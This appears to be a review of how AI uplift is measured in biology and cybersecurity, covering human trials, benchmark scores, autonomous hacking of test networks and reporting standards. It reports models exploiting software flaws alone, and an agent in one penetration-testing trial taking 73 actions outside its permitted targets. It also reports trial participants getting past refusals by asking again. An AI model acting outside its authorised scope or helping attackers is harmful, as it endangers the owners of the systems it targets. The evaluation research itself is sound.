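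Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which is the number of right answers per wrong answer with models divided by the same number without them. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. If accuracy without models was 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27%.

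The strict marking also makes the ratio larger. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 60% of the time will get the whole question right about 8% of the time. If a model raises their accuracy on each statement to 75%, that figure rises to about 24%, three times as high. A ratio of about four therefore does not mean that participants understood four times as much. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and people with models did better on that measure too, so strict marking does not explain the whole benefit.

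Other features of the study could have exaggerated the uplift. Most of the people answering the shorter questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers mention this as a reason not to expect cheating, but it also gave people without a model little incentive to keep searching for an hour and a half. Some participants had tested language models and written prompts before, so they were probably better at using models than most novices.

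The study's evidence about safeguards is weaker than its evidence about accuracy. A language model read comments from participants with models and found no mention of difficulty getting sensitive information in 89.6% of cases. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 89.6% of participants reporting little difficulty, but some may have had trouble and not written about it. The same language model labeled 22% of control cases "LLM refusal", although control participants had no model that could refuse them, so its labels may be unreliable.

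### Whether the novices really beat the experts

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which the study had expert scores. They scored about seven points lower than experts on the fourth, a molecular biology test.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Extra time alone cannot explain the result, since novices without models had just as long and averaged 5.1% on the virology test. But the experts might have scored well above 22.2% with another hour, so the comparison does not show that a novice with a model is as capable as an expert given the same time. It is still relevant to risk, because an attacker would not be limited to half an hour.

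The expert average for the DNA design task is misleading for a different reason. Liu and colleagues gave 12 biologists up to five hours for the task. Most had PhDs, and all had at least two years of programming experience. They averaged 33%, less than half the score of novices with models. But the published percentiles imply that five of the experts scored about 75% or more, so the other seven must have scored close to zero.

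Liu and colleagues suspect that the format held the experts back. The experts had to solve the problem by writing code, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Several submissions contained programming errors. Language models are good at writing code, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from help with programming rather than biology.

### Why people scored lower than their models

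On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 24 points below what appears to be the best model working alone, and on LAB-Bench they scored 18 points below it. A participant who pasted every question into that model and submitted its first answer would probably have scored higher.

Participants asked for direct answers in about 80% of cases. But in 83% of cases they also tried to check what the models told them, and in about half they were unsure which of several models to believe. A novice who checks a correct answer without understanding the subject may replace it with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

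Some of the gap may also come from the choice of model. Participants sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to various other models, and they could not know which would score highest. The study reports the models' average score on the pathogen test, and participants matched it almost exactly.

The largest gap was on an ABC-Bench task about the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, where novices scored zero with or without models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 working alone averaged 39% and experts averaged 22%. The comparison is imperfect because the model had software for testing its own work and the two studies may have used different versions of the task. Still, a developer who knew only the model's score would have expected novices to make some progress.

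A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a person gets from a model, and these results do not suggest a standard correction. The gap was close to zero on the pathogen test and 24 points on the molecular biology test, although the two tests have the same format. This complicates Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to predict uplift from benchmark scores, because their formula would have to account for such differences.

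Developers also can't rely on the gap for safety, because users could close much of it by learning to trust a good model's answer. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview suggests that the gap is not limited to novices, since the model alone did about as well as biologists using it.

Models' own scores have risen since the study. GPT-5.5, tested alone by SecureBio in April 2026, scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test. All three are far above the scores of the novices who used 2025 models, though novices' scores would not necessarily rise as much with newer models.

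### When a benchmark score is too low

A benchmark can also understate a model's usefulness, because a person using it can ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes. Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the Virology Capabilities Test measures only single exchanges. In Zhang and colleagues' study, scores with models improved over the session on most task sets, while scores without them barely changed. A participant's first answer therefore did not show the full benefit of having a model.

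Novices with models most clearly outscored the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, where they averaged 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working with a model at length is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But on 18 questions, these scores correspond to five right answers and just under four, and a difference of about one answer is very weak evidence. Some participants had also found these questions online.

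In a more convincing example, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot that joins harmless pieces of DNA. In the benchmark's computer simulation, the model sometimes submitted a program without testing it thoroughly. In the laboratory, a person tried to run each program and sent any error messages back to the model until the program worked. The robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in the simulation.

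The person had described the equipment and materials to the model but had not changed the programs. This limited help was enough to turn programs that would have failed the benchmark into working ones. Three experiments with a standard commercial kit are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### From a benchmark question to a finished project

Zhang and colleagues' participants answered separate questions and did no laboratory work, so their higher scores don't show that they could complete a project. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the study with Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from models of the same period. It concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The main results of both studies fit that conclusion, but in the reanalysis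 of the laboratory trial, about half of the cloning plans from people with models were unworkable, which is an intellectual failure. By contrast, novices with models averaged 77.8% on the DNA design task in Zhang and colleagues' study, though they could program and the task told them exactly what to design.

Someone carrying out a real project must also know when an answer is wrong. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them. Models therefore improved people's judgment of their own answers but left them badly overconfident.

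Neither trial tested another possibility raised in the commentary, that a novice could design an experiment with a model and then have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the quality of the design would matter more. Testing this would require following a design for a harmless task through to a physical result, with a control group working without models.

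## Cyber assessments in 2026: people with AI help, and models acting alone

From September 2025 to January 2026, RAND ran a hacking trial with 157 people and found little clear evidence that AI helped them complete an attack. By April 2026, an AI agent could solve the same challenges almost unaided. Developers now judge cyber risk mainly by testing what their models can do alone. Such tests come closer to measuring harm in cybersecurity than in biology, but they leave out much of what a real attacker faces.

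### RAND's randomized trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to study how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recruited novices and more technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity. They randomly gave half the participants access to AI tools and the other half none. The models, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

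Participants had eight hours. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack, and covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers compared how many people finished each chain, how well they did on the questions within it, and how long they took.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
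|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share completing the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Most differences in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was too small to estimate it precisely. If half the participants were novices and 30% of them could finish the easiest chain unaided, the 95% confidence interval for an 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain. On similar assumptions, its interval would run from about −18 to +44 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly say there is limited evidence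 that novices benefit more.

Success rates on the harder attack chains were close to zero in both groups, so these chains could hardly reveal any uplift in completion. But the results do show that chatbots from 2025 did not enable people like the participants to carry out these attacks.

The speed figures compare only people who finished, and random assignment does not guarantee that the finishers in the two groups were alike. For example, if AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

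Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, and helped less with the later steps. A count of completed attacks would not have shown these early gains. But participants knew whether they had AI, so some people in the control group may have given up early out of disappointment.

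Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times to get an answer. The trial therefore measured how much models helped people with safeguards on, and may understate what participants could have done with a helpful-only model.

RAND's separate control group avoids the main flaw of Meta's 2024 study, in which 62 employees always worked without the model first. Eight hours also gave people more time to learn how to use a model. But separate groups require more participants. With about 78 people in each group, RAND had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from, say, 30% to 52%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller increase.

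Novices also had the larger estimated gain in Meta's study, but a contest held by Hack The Box had the opposite result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them attempted 36 challenges over three days. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The contest was not a randomized trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in more than their tools. Agents may also favor experts more than chatbots do, because a beginner cannot tell when an agent is wasting hours on a hopeless approach.

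### The same challenges with an agent

In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands itself, using the Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

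RAND published the human trial less than a month before this follow-up, but the trial's main finding was already of little use for judging current risk. The models had improved and the software around them had also changed, so the follow-up does not show which mattered more. An agent carries out its own suggestions, which removes steps where the trial's participants could get stuck.

AISI's measurements suggest that any trial of this kind will go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length more than tripled between RAND's first sessions and the publication of its results.

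Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They did not test this with novices, but their results come close to showing it, because the agent's operator had so little to do. They acknowledge that installation may still put off some non-technical people, but expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help with it.

One model also took advantage of progress a different model had made on the same target. This is a danger for organizations that only partly clean up after an attack. It also complicates testing, since a model that finds another model's work still in place will look faster and cheaper than it is.

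### What the automated suites measure

The cyber section of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview contains no human trial. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, the model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used, in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

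Firefox 147, named after a version of the web browser, tests a more dangerous skill. The model starts from 50 types of crash that an earlier Claude model found and tries to develop a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. Anthropic allows five attempts for each type, 250 in all. The test leaves out some of the browser's defenses, so a success does not mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

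The 250 attempts also amount to far fewer than 250 separate tests, because almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without them than with them. Anthropic suspects that the model had identified the two flaws as promising but lacked the skill to exploit them, and did better when it had to use others.

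Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the restriction. The most important cyber decision of the year so far was therefore based on what the model did to real software, rather than on a human trial or a formal threshold.

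By July, the tests had changed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports five suites: Firefox 147, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, measures how well a model can find flaws and then exploit them with minimal human steering, according to SecurityWeek. ExploitBench and ExploitGym focus on exploitation. Anthropic says academic researchers created ExploitGym, with contributions from security specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It covers 898 real flaws that developers have since patched.

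Quartz (2026) and *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quote some of the July results, which compare Opus 5 with the more capable Claude Mythos 5.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, rate of finding flaws | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score for exploitation | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 |

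Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equal at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them. If Anthropic had published only the first row, Opus 5 would have looked as dangerous as Mythos 5. The gap between them also depends on the time limit. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six, which is the more relevant result for a patient attacker.

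New benchmarks do not stay useful for long. Epoch AI welcomed ExploitBench and ExploitGym because older tests were nearly saturated and did not show how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. According to *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September. The previous model had scored 78.5%.

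GPT-6 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), the rating means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. This definition concerns what a model can do by itself, so a human uplift trial could not settle whether a model meets it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, by contrast, concerns how much a model would help a novice.

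*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from failures. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
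| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the difficulty labels are poor predictors of how well a model will do. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A developer could therefore be wrong to expect a model to master easy tasks before it attempts hard ones.

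### Why a model's own success means more in cybersecurity

An agent that breaks into a test network has done the kind of work that would cause harm on a real one, whereas a correct biology answer can cause harm only if someone carries it out in a laboratory. A computer can also check immediately whether the agent succeeded, while specialists may disagree for days about whether a written biological plan would work.

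A high benchmark score is stronger evidence of risk in cybersecurity than in biology. If an agent reliably completes an attack alone, anyone who can start it, get past its safeguards and let it run can expect a similar result on a similar target. A human trial on that task would mostly confirm that people can start the agent. A trial could show more for Llama 3 in 2024, because that model could not complete an attack by itself.

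People can still make an AI agent perform worse. In Yu and colleagues' penetration-testing trial, the agent scored 76 by itself, while the median score of the people using it was 56.5. Some of them would have scored higher by letting the agent work alone, which an attacker could choose to do.

AISI provides the strongest evidence of what models can now do alone. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

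The models received an objective and no further help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks.

The jump from no successes to success in every run also shows a weakness of pass-or-fail tests. Models may improve for months without completing the attack, until a slightly better one completes it every time. FrontierCyber's scores, which cover many separate challenges, had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve some difficult problems.

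Attackers with little skill already use AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes one who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack. The attack succeeded against devices with weak passwords and no second login step. This case supports the concern about novices. But attacks with stolen passwords are much older than language models, so nobody knows how much the same person could have done without AI.

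### What the test networks leave out

AISI acknowledges that its test networks had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts, so a model could succeed with noisy behavior that might get it caught on a defended network. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual computers, but still had no security team watching the network and no response to an intrusion.

Zorz lists other ways the test network differed from a real company's. It was small, had no real users, and, unlike most organizations' networks, did not rely on cloud services. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network also lacked patches released since September 2026. The result stands, but together these differences make it unsafe to assume that the models would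 succeed as consistently against a well-run company.

Gaining control of a network is only part of a criminal operation. Attackers also choose victims, decide which information is valuable, avoid attention and find a way to profit. AISI gave the models a single narrow goal, so the test included little of this work.

Yu and colleagues' trial gives some indication of how much judgment could matter. The researchers told participants which parts of the network they could attack. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent went outside those limits, compared with two of the 20 without it. People with the agent took 505 actions outside the limits, 87% of them by four people, while those without it took 8. The agent working alone took 73. Such actions are a serious breach of the rules for a security professional, and they could waste a criminal's time and attract attention, which a test without defenders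 would not penalize.

Some of the missing features could make models look less dangerous than they are. AISI points out that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. In its review of real misuse, Anthropic found that the software attackers build around a model distinguishes the most dangerous attackers better than their hacking techniques do. The most dangerous attackers design systems that link the stages of an attack with little human input. A standard suite tests a model in the developer's setup, so it can miss what the model could do in a system built by a skilled attacker.

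An automated score can thus overestimate what a model could do against a defended network and underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with its help. Developers cannot assume these errors cancel out, because they apply to different situations. A novice attacking a neglected server and an expert attacking a bank would need separate estimates.

### What a human trial can still answer

A trial that compares people with and without AI can measure little on tasks that models complete alone. It is more useful on tasks that models still fail, such as FrontierCyber's elite challenges, where a person might supply the missing step. For example, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated network that controls industrial equipment, but a specialist working with it might succeed.

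In Yu and colleagues' trial, people working with the agent often reached the internal network, which the agent alone never did. Participants intervened 1,131 times, most often after the agent had gained its first access. In almost half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next.

Human skill also mattered without AI. The highest score in the trial, 158, came from a participant without the agent, while the best score with it was 135. People without AI found 16 weaknesses that everyone with the agent missed, including 11 of the more serious ones. Yu and colleagues observed that people using the same model tended to follow similar paths. If that pattern holds, an expert who knows which areas the agent tends not to search could gain more from it than the average participant did.

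Trials can also test the public version of a model. AISI switched off the safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. In RAND's trial, refusals slowed people down, but many kept asking. Automated tests can count refusals, but they cannot show whether a novice would give up, rephrase the request or turn to another model.

After their human trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommended making studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments. They also wanted researchers to focus on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. The agent's success a few weeks later strengthens the case for this, because a trial on steps that a model can already do alone would waste participants' time.

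Sperisen and colleagues argue that assessments now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They note that AI may also help defenders, which tests of attackers alone don't measure. If both sides improve equally, attackers may achieve no more than before, even if tests of their abilities show a large gain. Assessments with defenders would cost more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were. A model that fails against a bank's security team might still succeed against a small hospital with no security staff on duty at night.

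## Cost, speed and standards of reporting

A human trial can cost about as much as a benchmark. Time is the bigger obstacle, because developers can replace a model before a trial of it ends. Outsiders need to know how a test was run before they can judge its result, and two recent standards set out what researchers should report.

### Money and working hours

Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its organizers, writing for METR. The organizer puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million, and calls the trial's cost comparable. That is fair for LAB-Bench, but the virology test cost about a fifth as much as the trial, and testers can rerun it on a new model for very little. METR responds that models beat most benchmarks within months, which raises the yearly cost of relying on them.

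Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. Active Site would have needed about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate, which would cost $6.2 million at the same average cost per person. But METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the larger trial would probably cost less than about $4 million.

METR also says that once researchers have recruited participants, adding another AI model is straightforward. This is true if everyone can choose among several models, as they could in Active Site's trial, but measuring the effect of each model would require a separate group for each.

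Skilled staff are harder to find than funding. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. According to METR, the main barrier to running more trials is the shortage of such staff, especially people who can organize a complex study.

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon do not appear to have published what their trials cost, but the designs they and others reported show roughly how much of the participants' time each study took.

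| Study | People | Working time per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, hacking | 62 | 2 hours | 124 hours |
| OpenAI, biology questions | 100 | about 3 hours, at most 5 | about 300 hours |
| Anthropic, protocol trial of Mythos Preview | 28 | up to 16 hours | up to 448 hours |
| RAND, hacking | 157 | up to 8 hours | up to 1,256 hours |
| RAND, attack planning in 2023 (12 main teams) | 36 | up to 80 hours | up to 2,880 hours |
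| Gupta and colleagues, attack planning | 527 | 6 hours, plus 4 for one group | over 3,100 hours |
| Active Site, laboratory work | 153 | up to 156 hours | up to 23,868 hours |

Active Site's total equals about 12 years of full-time work. The table leaves out Meta's chemical and biological study because Meta did not report the number of teams.

Benchmarks also need people to write and check the questions and to provide a human baseline. In ABC-Bench, the baseline for the DNA design task alone took up to 60 hours of biologists' time.

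### The cost of grading

Written plans and protocols also need graders. At least four specialists graded each plan in the study by Gupta and colleagues, which required more than 2,100 gradings. If each took half an hour, the grading alone would have taken experts over 1,000 hours.

RAND has tested a cheaper way to assess models' biological capabilities. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models answer knowledge questions and write instructions for common laboratory techniques. An automated grader then scored the instructions against rubrics. In preliminary tests, the grader did as well as human experts, but the researchers say a firm conclusion needs a more rigorous study. It is unclear how much money the method saves.

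They mention the difficulty of writing a rubric that accounts for the order of the steps. This could matter a great deal, because instructions that include every step but reverse two of them might earn most of the points and still fail in the laboratory. A developer could reduce the risk by having specialists check a random sample of the automatic grades and every answer that scores close to a level of concern.

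Automated grading can reduce the need for human graders. Persaud and colleagues suggest that it could also reduce the need for slow, expensive studies with human participants, but a developer that wants to know what people achieve with a model still has to recruit people to use it.

### Trials that outlast the models they test

According to METR, companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. Participants in Active Site's trial worked for eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Anthropic gains some time by testing an earlier snapshot of each model.

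A model can also change during a trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed while planning a study that a model had begun to refuse more requests. Its name had not changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the model group gets such an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing model. If only some people get it, participants in the same group are no longer using the same model. The interviewees proposed that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

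METR proposes a separate series of trials, about two a year, to check whether benchmark scores still predict how much models help people. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model between trials. At Active Site's price, two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million, which AI companies could share or government institutes could pay. METR also suggests a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. Researchers would also have to keep recruiting control participants, because the web and people's familiarity with AI change over time.

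Two trials a year would allow few comparisons with benchmark scores, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the gap between a model's own score and its users' scores varied from almost nothing to 24 points. The trials could still show that a benchmark had become misleading, for instance if benchmark scores had barely changed since the last trial but novices had become far more successful. They would be less informative about a new model that scored well above any model tested with people.

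The proposal suits closed models, for which METR considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model would have to delay release until the trial was finished.

Even a closed developer could face months of delay if it started work on safeguards only after a trial found a problem. METR believes that recent filters for weapons-related content probably took teams of engineers months to build. It recommends developing safeguards early and deciding in advance which trial results would require their use.

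Researchers could also shorten the preparation for a trial. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted organizations to build shared libraries of tasks, so that each new study would not have to design its own. Another interviewee suggested having AI agents attempt the tasks first, to find badly designed tasks and unintended shortcuts cheaply. Agents may behave very differently from people, so these test runs can help researchers design a trial but cannot replace it.

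Benchmarks avoid most of these delays. SecureBio maintains a public dashboard with results from more than a dozen biology measures, covering models from nine companies over more than three years. No series of human trials could produce such a record at a reasonable cost. But leading models have passed the expert baselines on the dashboard, which is partly meant to detect when a test has become saturated.

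Keeping a benchmark's questions private helps keep them out of models' training data. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are sensible, so readers depend on the developer's description.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in 2025 to improve such descriptions. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Drafts received comments from 23 outside experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

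The criteria do not cover human trials. For these, an appendix offers preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run them.

| | Criteria for benchmarks | Preliminary advice for human trials |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | what kind of attacker and weapon the test concerns, with a sample question and answer | how and why researchers chose the task, and whether they consulted specialists |
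| Model | exact version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | models available, active safeguards and tools |
| People | who provided the human baseline, how long they had and what resources they used | how researchers recruited participants, their education, and their experience of biology and AI |
| Grading | how graders or grading software worked and how well they agreed | no separate advice |
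| Uncertainty | margin of error and number of runs | what the study had enough statistical power to show |
| Possible faults | limits of the test and disagreements about the result | steps against cheating, and notable cases of it |

One of the most useful criteria is that a developer should state which results would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before testing. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a score below 60% on an easy test would be strong evidence that the ability is absent, while a higher score would only mean that more tests were needed. When a developer commits to such a rule before testing, readers will notice if it later explains away an unwelcome score.

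Developers should also report how long their staff had to consider the results before release. This would show readers whether a safety test could still have influenced the decision.

STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed benchmark could earn full marks if the developer described it completely. But complete reporting is rare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacking, although they were among the most detailed available.

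According to the appendix, many of the people interviewed also thought that writing a plan, as in the paper exercises run by Meta and OpenAI, was a highly dubious substitute for a real attempt. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but they carry other risks, such as injury. Participants may also share equipment, so one person's contaminated workspace can ruin several others' samples. Their results are then no longer independent, and a standard analysis will overstate the trial's precision.

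### Keeping dangerous details secret

Full reporting can be hazardous because an attacker might learn what to try from a detailed description of a biological test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers by how widely companies should share it. The Forum's members are AI companies, so the tiers represent the industry's view of what the public should see.

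Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms publicly what it has seen. This compromise is reasonable for test questions and finished attack plans, but it doesn't justify withholding sample sizes or average scores.

### The 2026 principles for randomized trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, is a fuller standard for human trials. Its 33 guidelines are based on five questions about a study: whether it measured the ability it was meant to measure, whether the AI model caused the difference, which people and situations the result applies to, how large and how certain the effect is, and whether others can check the work.

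The paper includes a template that requires researchers to state their main finding precisely. For Active Site's trial, the result would read something like this: among 153 novices, 5.2% of those with access to AI models in mid-2025 completed three laboratory tasks within eight weeks, compared with 6.6% of those with internet access alone, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This wording makes clear that the trial does not rule out a large effect, which the phrase "no significant uplift" hides.

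Several guidelines concern preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. The researchers should name a single main outcome and report any later change to the plan. Preregistration usually protects against researchers who try many analyses until one shows an effect. In a safety test, the temptation may be the opposite, since a developer that wants to release a model benefits from finding no effect. The developer should therefore also record how many people it will test and how large an effect it would consider worrying, both of which the guidelines cover.

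Under the guidelines on sample size, researchers without earlier evidence should plan to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at the 0.5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 170 to 300 people in each group, at least twice as many as Active Site had. Testing whether a model helps novices more than experts would require roughly four times as many people. A company that followed this rule for every release would run very few trials, if any.

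The paper ranks studies by how far others can check them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data and analysis code. At the third, an independent party confirms that the data and code are complete and produce the reported results. At the highest, others try to repeat the analysis or the whole experiment. Sharing data is easy for a harmless task, but nobody should publish chat logs in which participants plan a biological attack. An independent body could still check such a study in private, much as it would under STREAM.

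Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and the paper calls for expert review and pilot studies before governments or companies rely on the guidelines.

### Control groups that use AI

Both documents cover control participants who use AI against the rules. This is less of a problem in medical trials, because patients given a placebo usually cannot get the new drug elsewhere.

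Control-group participants who secretly use the model can greatly reduce the uplift a trial measures. In a hypothetical example, a model raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%. If 30% of the control group use it and benefit just as much, 26% of that group will succeed. The measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 14, and the trial needs more than twice as many participants to detect it.

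The principles recommend comparing everyone according to their assigned group, including those who broke the rules. Leaving them out would undo the benefit of random assignment, because they may differ from other participants in skill or motivation. Researchers can then make a second estimate that corrects for cheating by dividing the measured uplift by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who used AI. In the example, everyone in the model group and 30% of the control group used it, so the measured uplift of 14 points is corrected to 14 ÷ 0.7, or 20 points.

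The correction works only if the researchers know how many people cheated. The principles therefore call for activity logs, screen recordings or similar records. In Active Site's trial, four of 76 control participants admitted using AI, which would have hidden only about 5% of any effect, but others may have used it without admitting it.

Logs help less when AI is part of the web itself, since language models now generate some of the pages people find. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic's control condition was meant to represent the online resources of 2023. Researchers can block AI search features and some websites, but they can't fully restore the web of 2023. A report should at least list what the control group could use.

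Real attackers may be highly motivated, so participants also need a reason to try hard. The STREAM appendix suggests paying them an hourly rate that matches their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses make cheating more rewarding, which is another reason to monitor the control group.

People who have a model may work harder than people who do not. The principles recommend recording how long participants work and how often they revise their answers, then reporting results with and without adjusting for time. Both results are needed because extra effort may be part of the uplift, as RAND's researchers suspected in their hacking trial.

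### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It covers both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The code does not require human uplift studies. It commits companies that sign it to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and lists eight example methods, including human uplift studies, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. The list uses "and/or", so companies can choose among the methods. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also describes human uplift studies as one example of how to meet the requirement.

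This is a little surprising, because the code defines both the weapons risk and the cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Whether a model does that depends on what people can achieve with it, yet a company can assess this without testing people.

Whatever method a company chooses, the code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", including results that others can reproduce. Its rules for evaluations do not set a minimum number of participants or mention statistical power. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That minimum would be enough for a planning exercise that researchers had already prepared, but Active Site's trial took twice as long.

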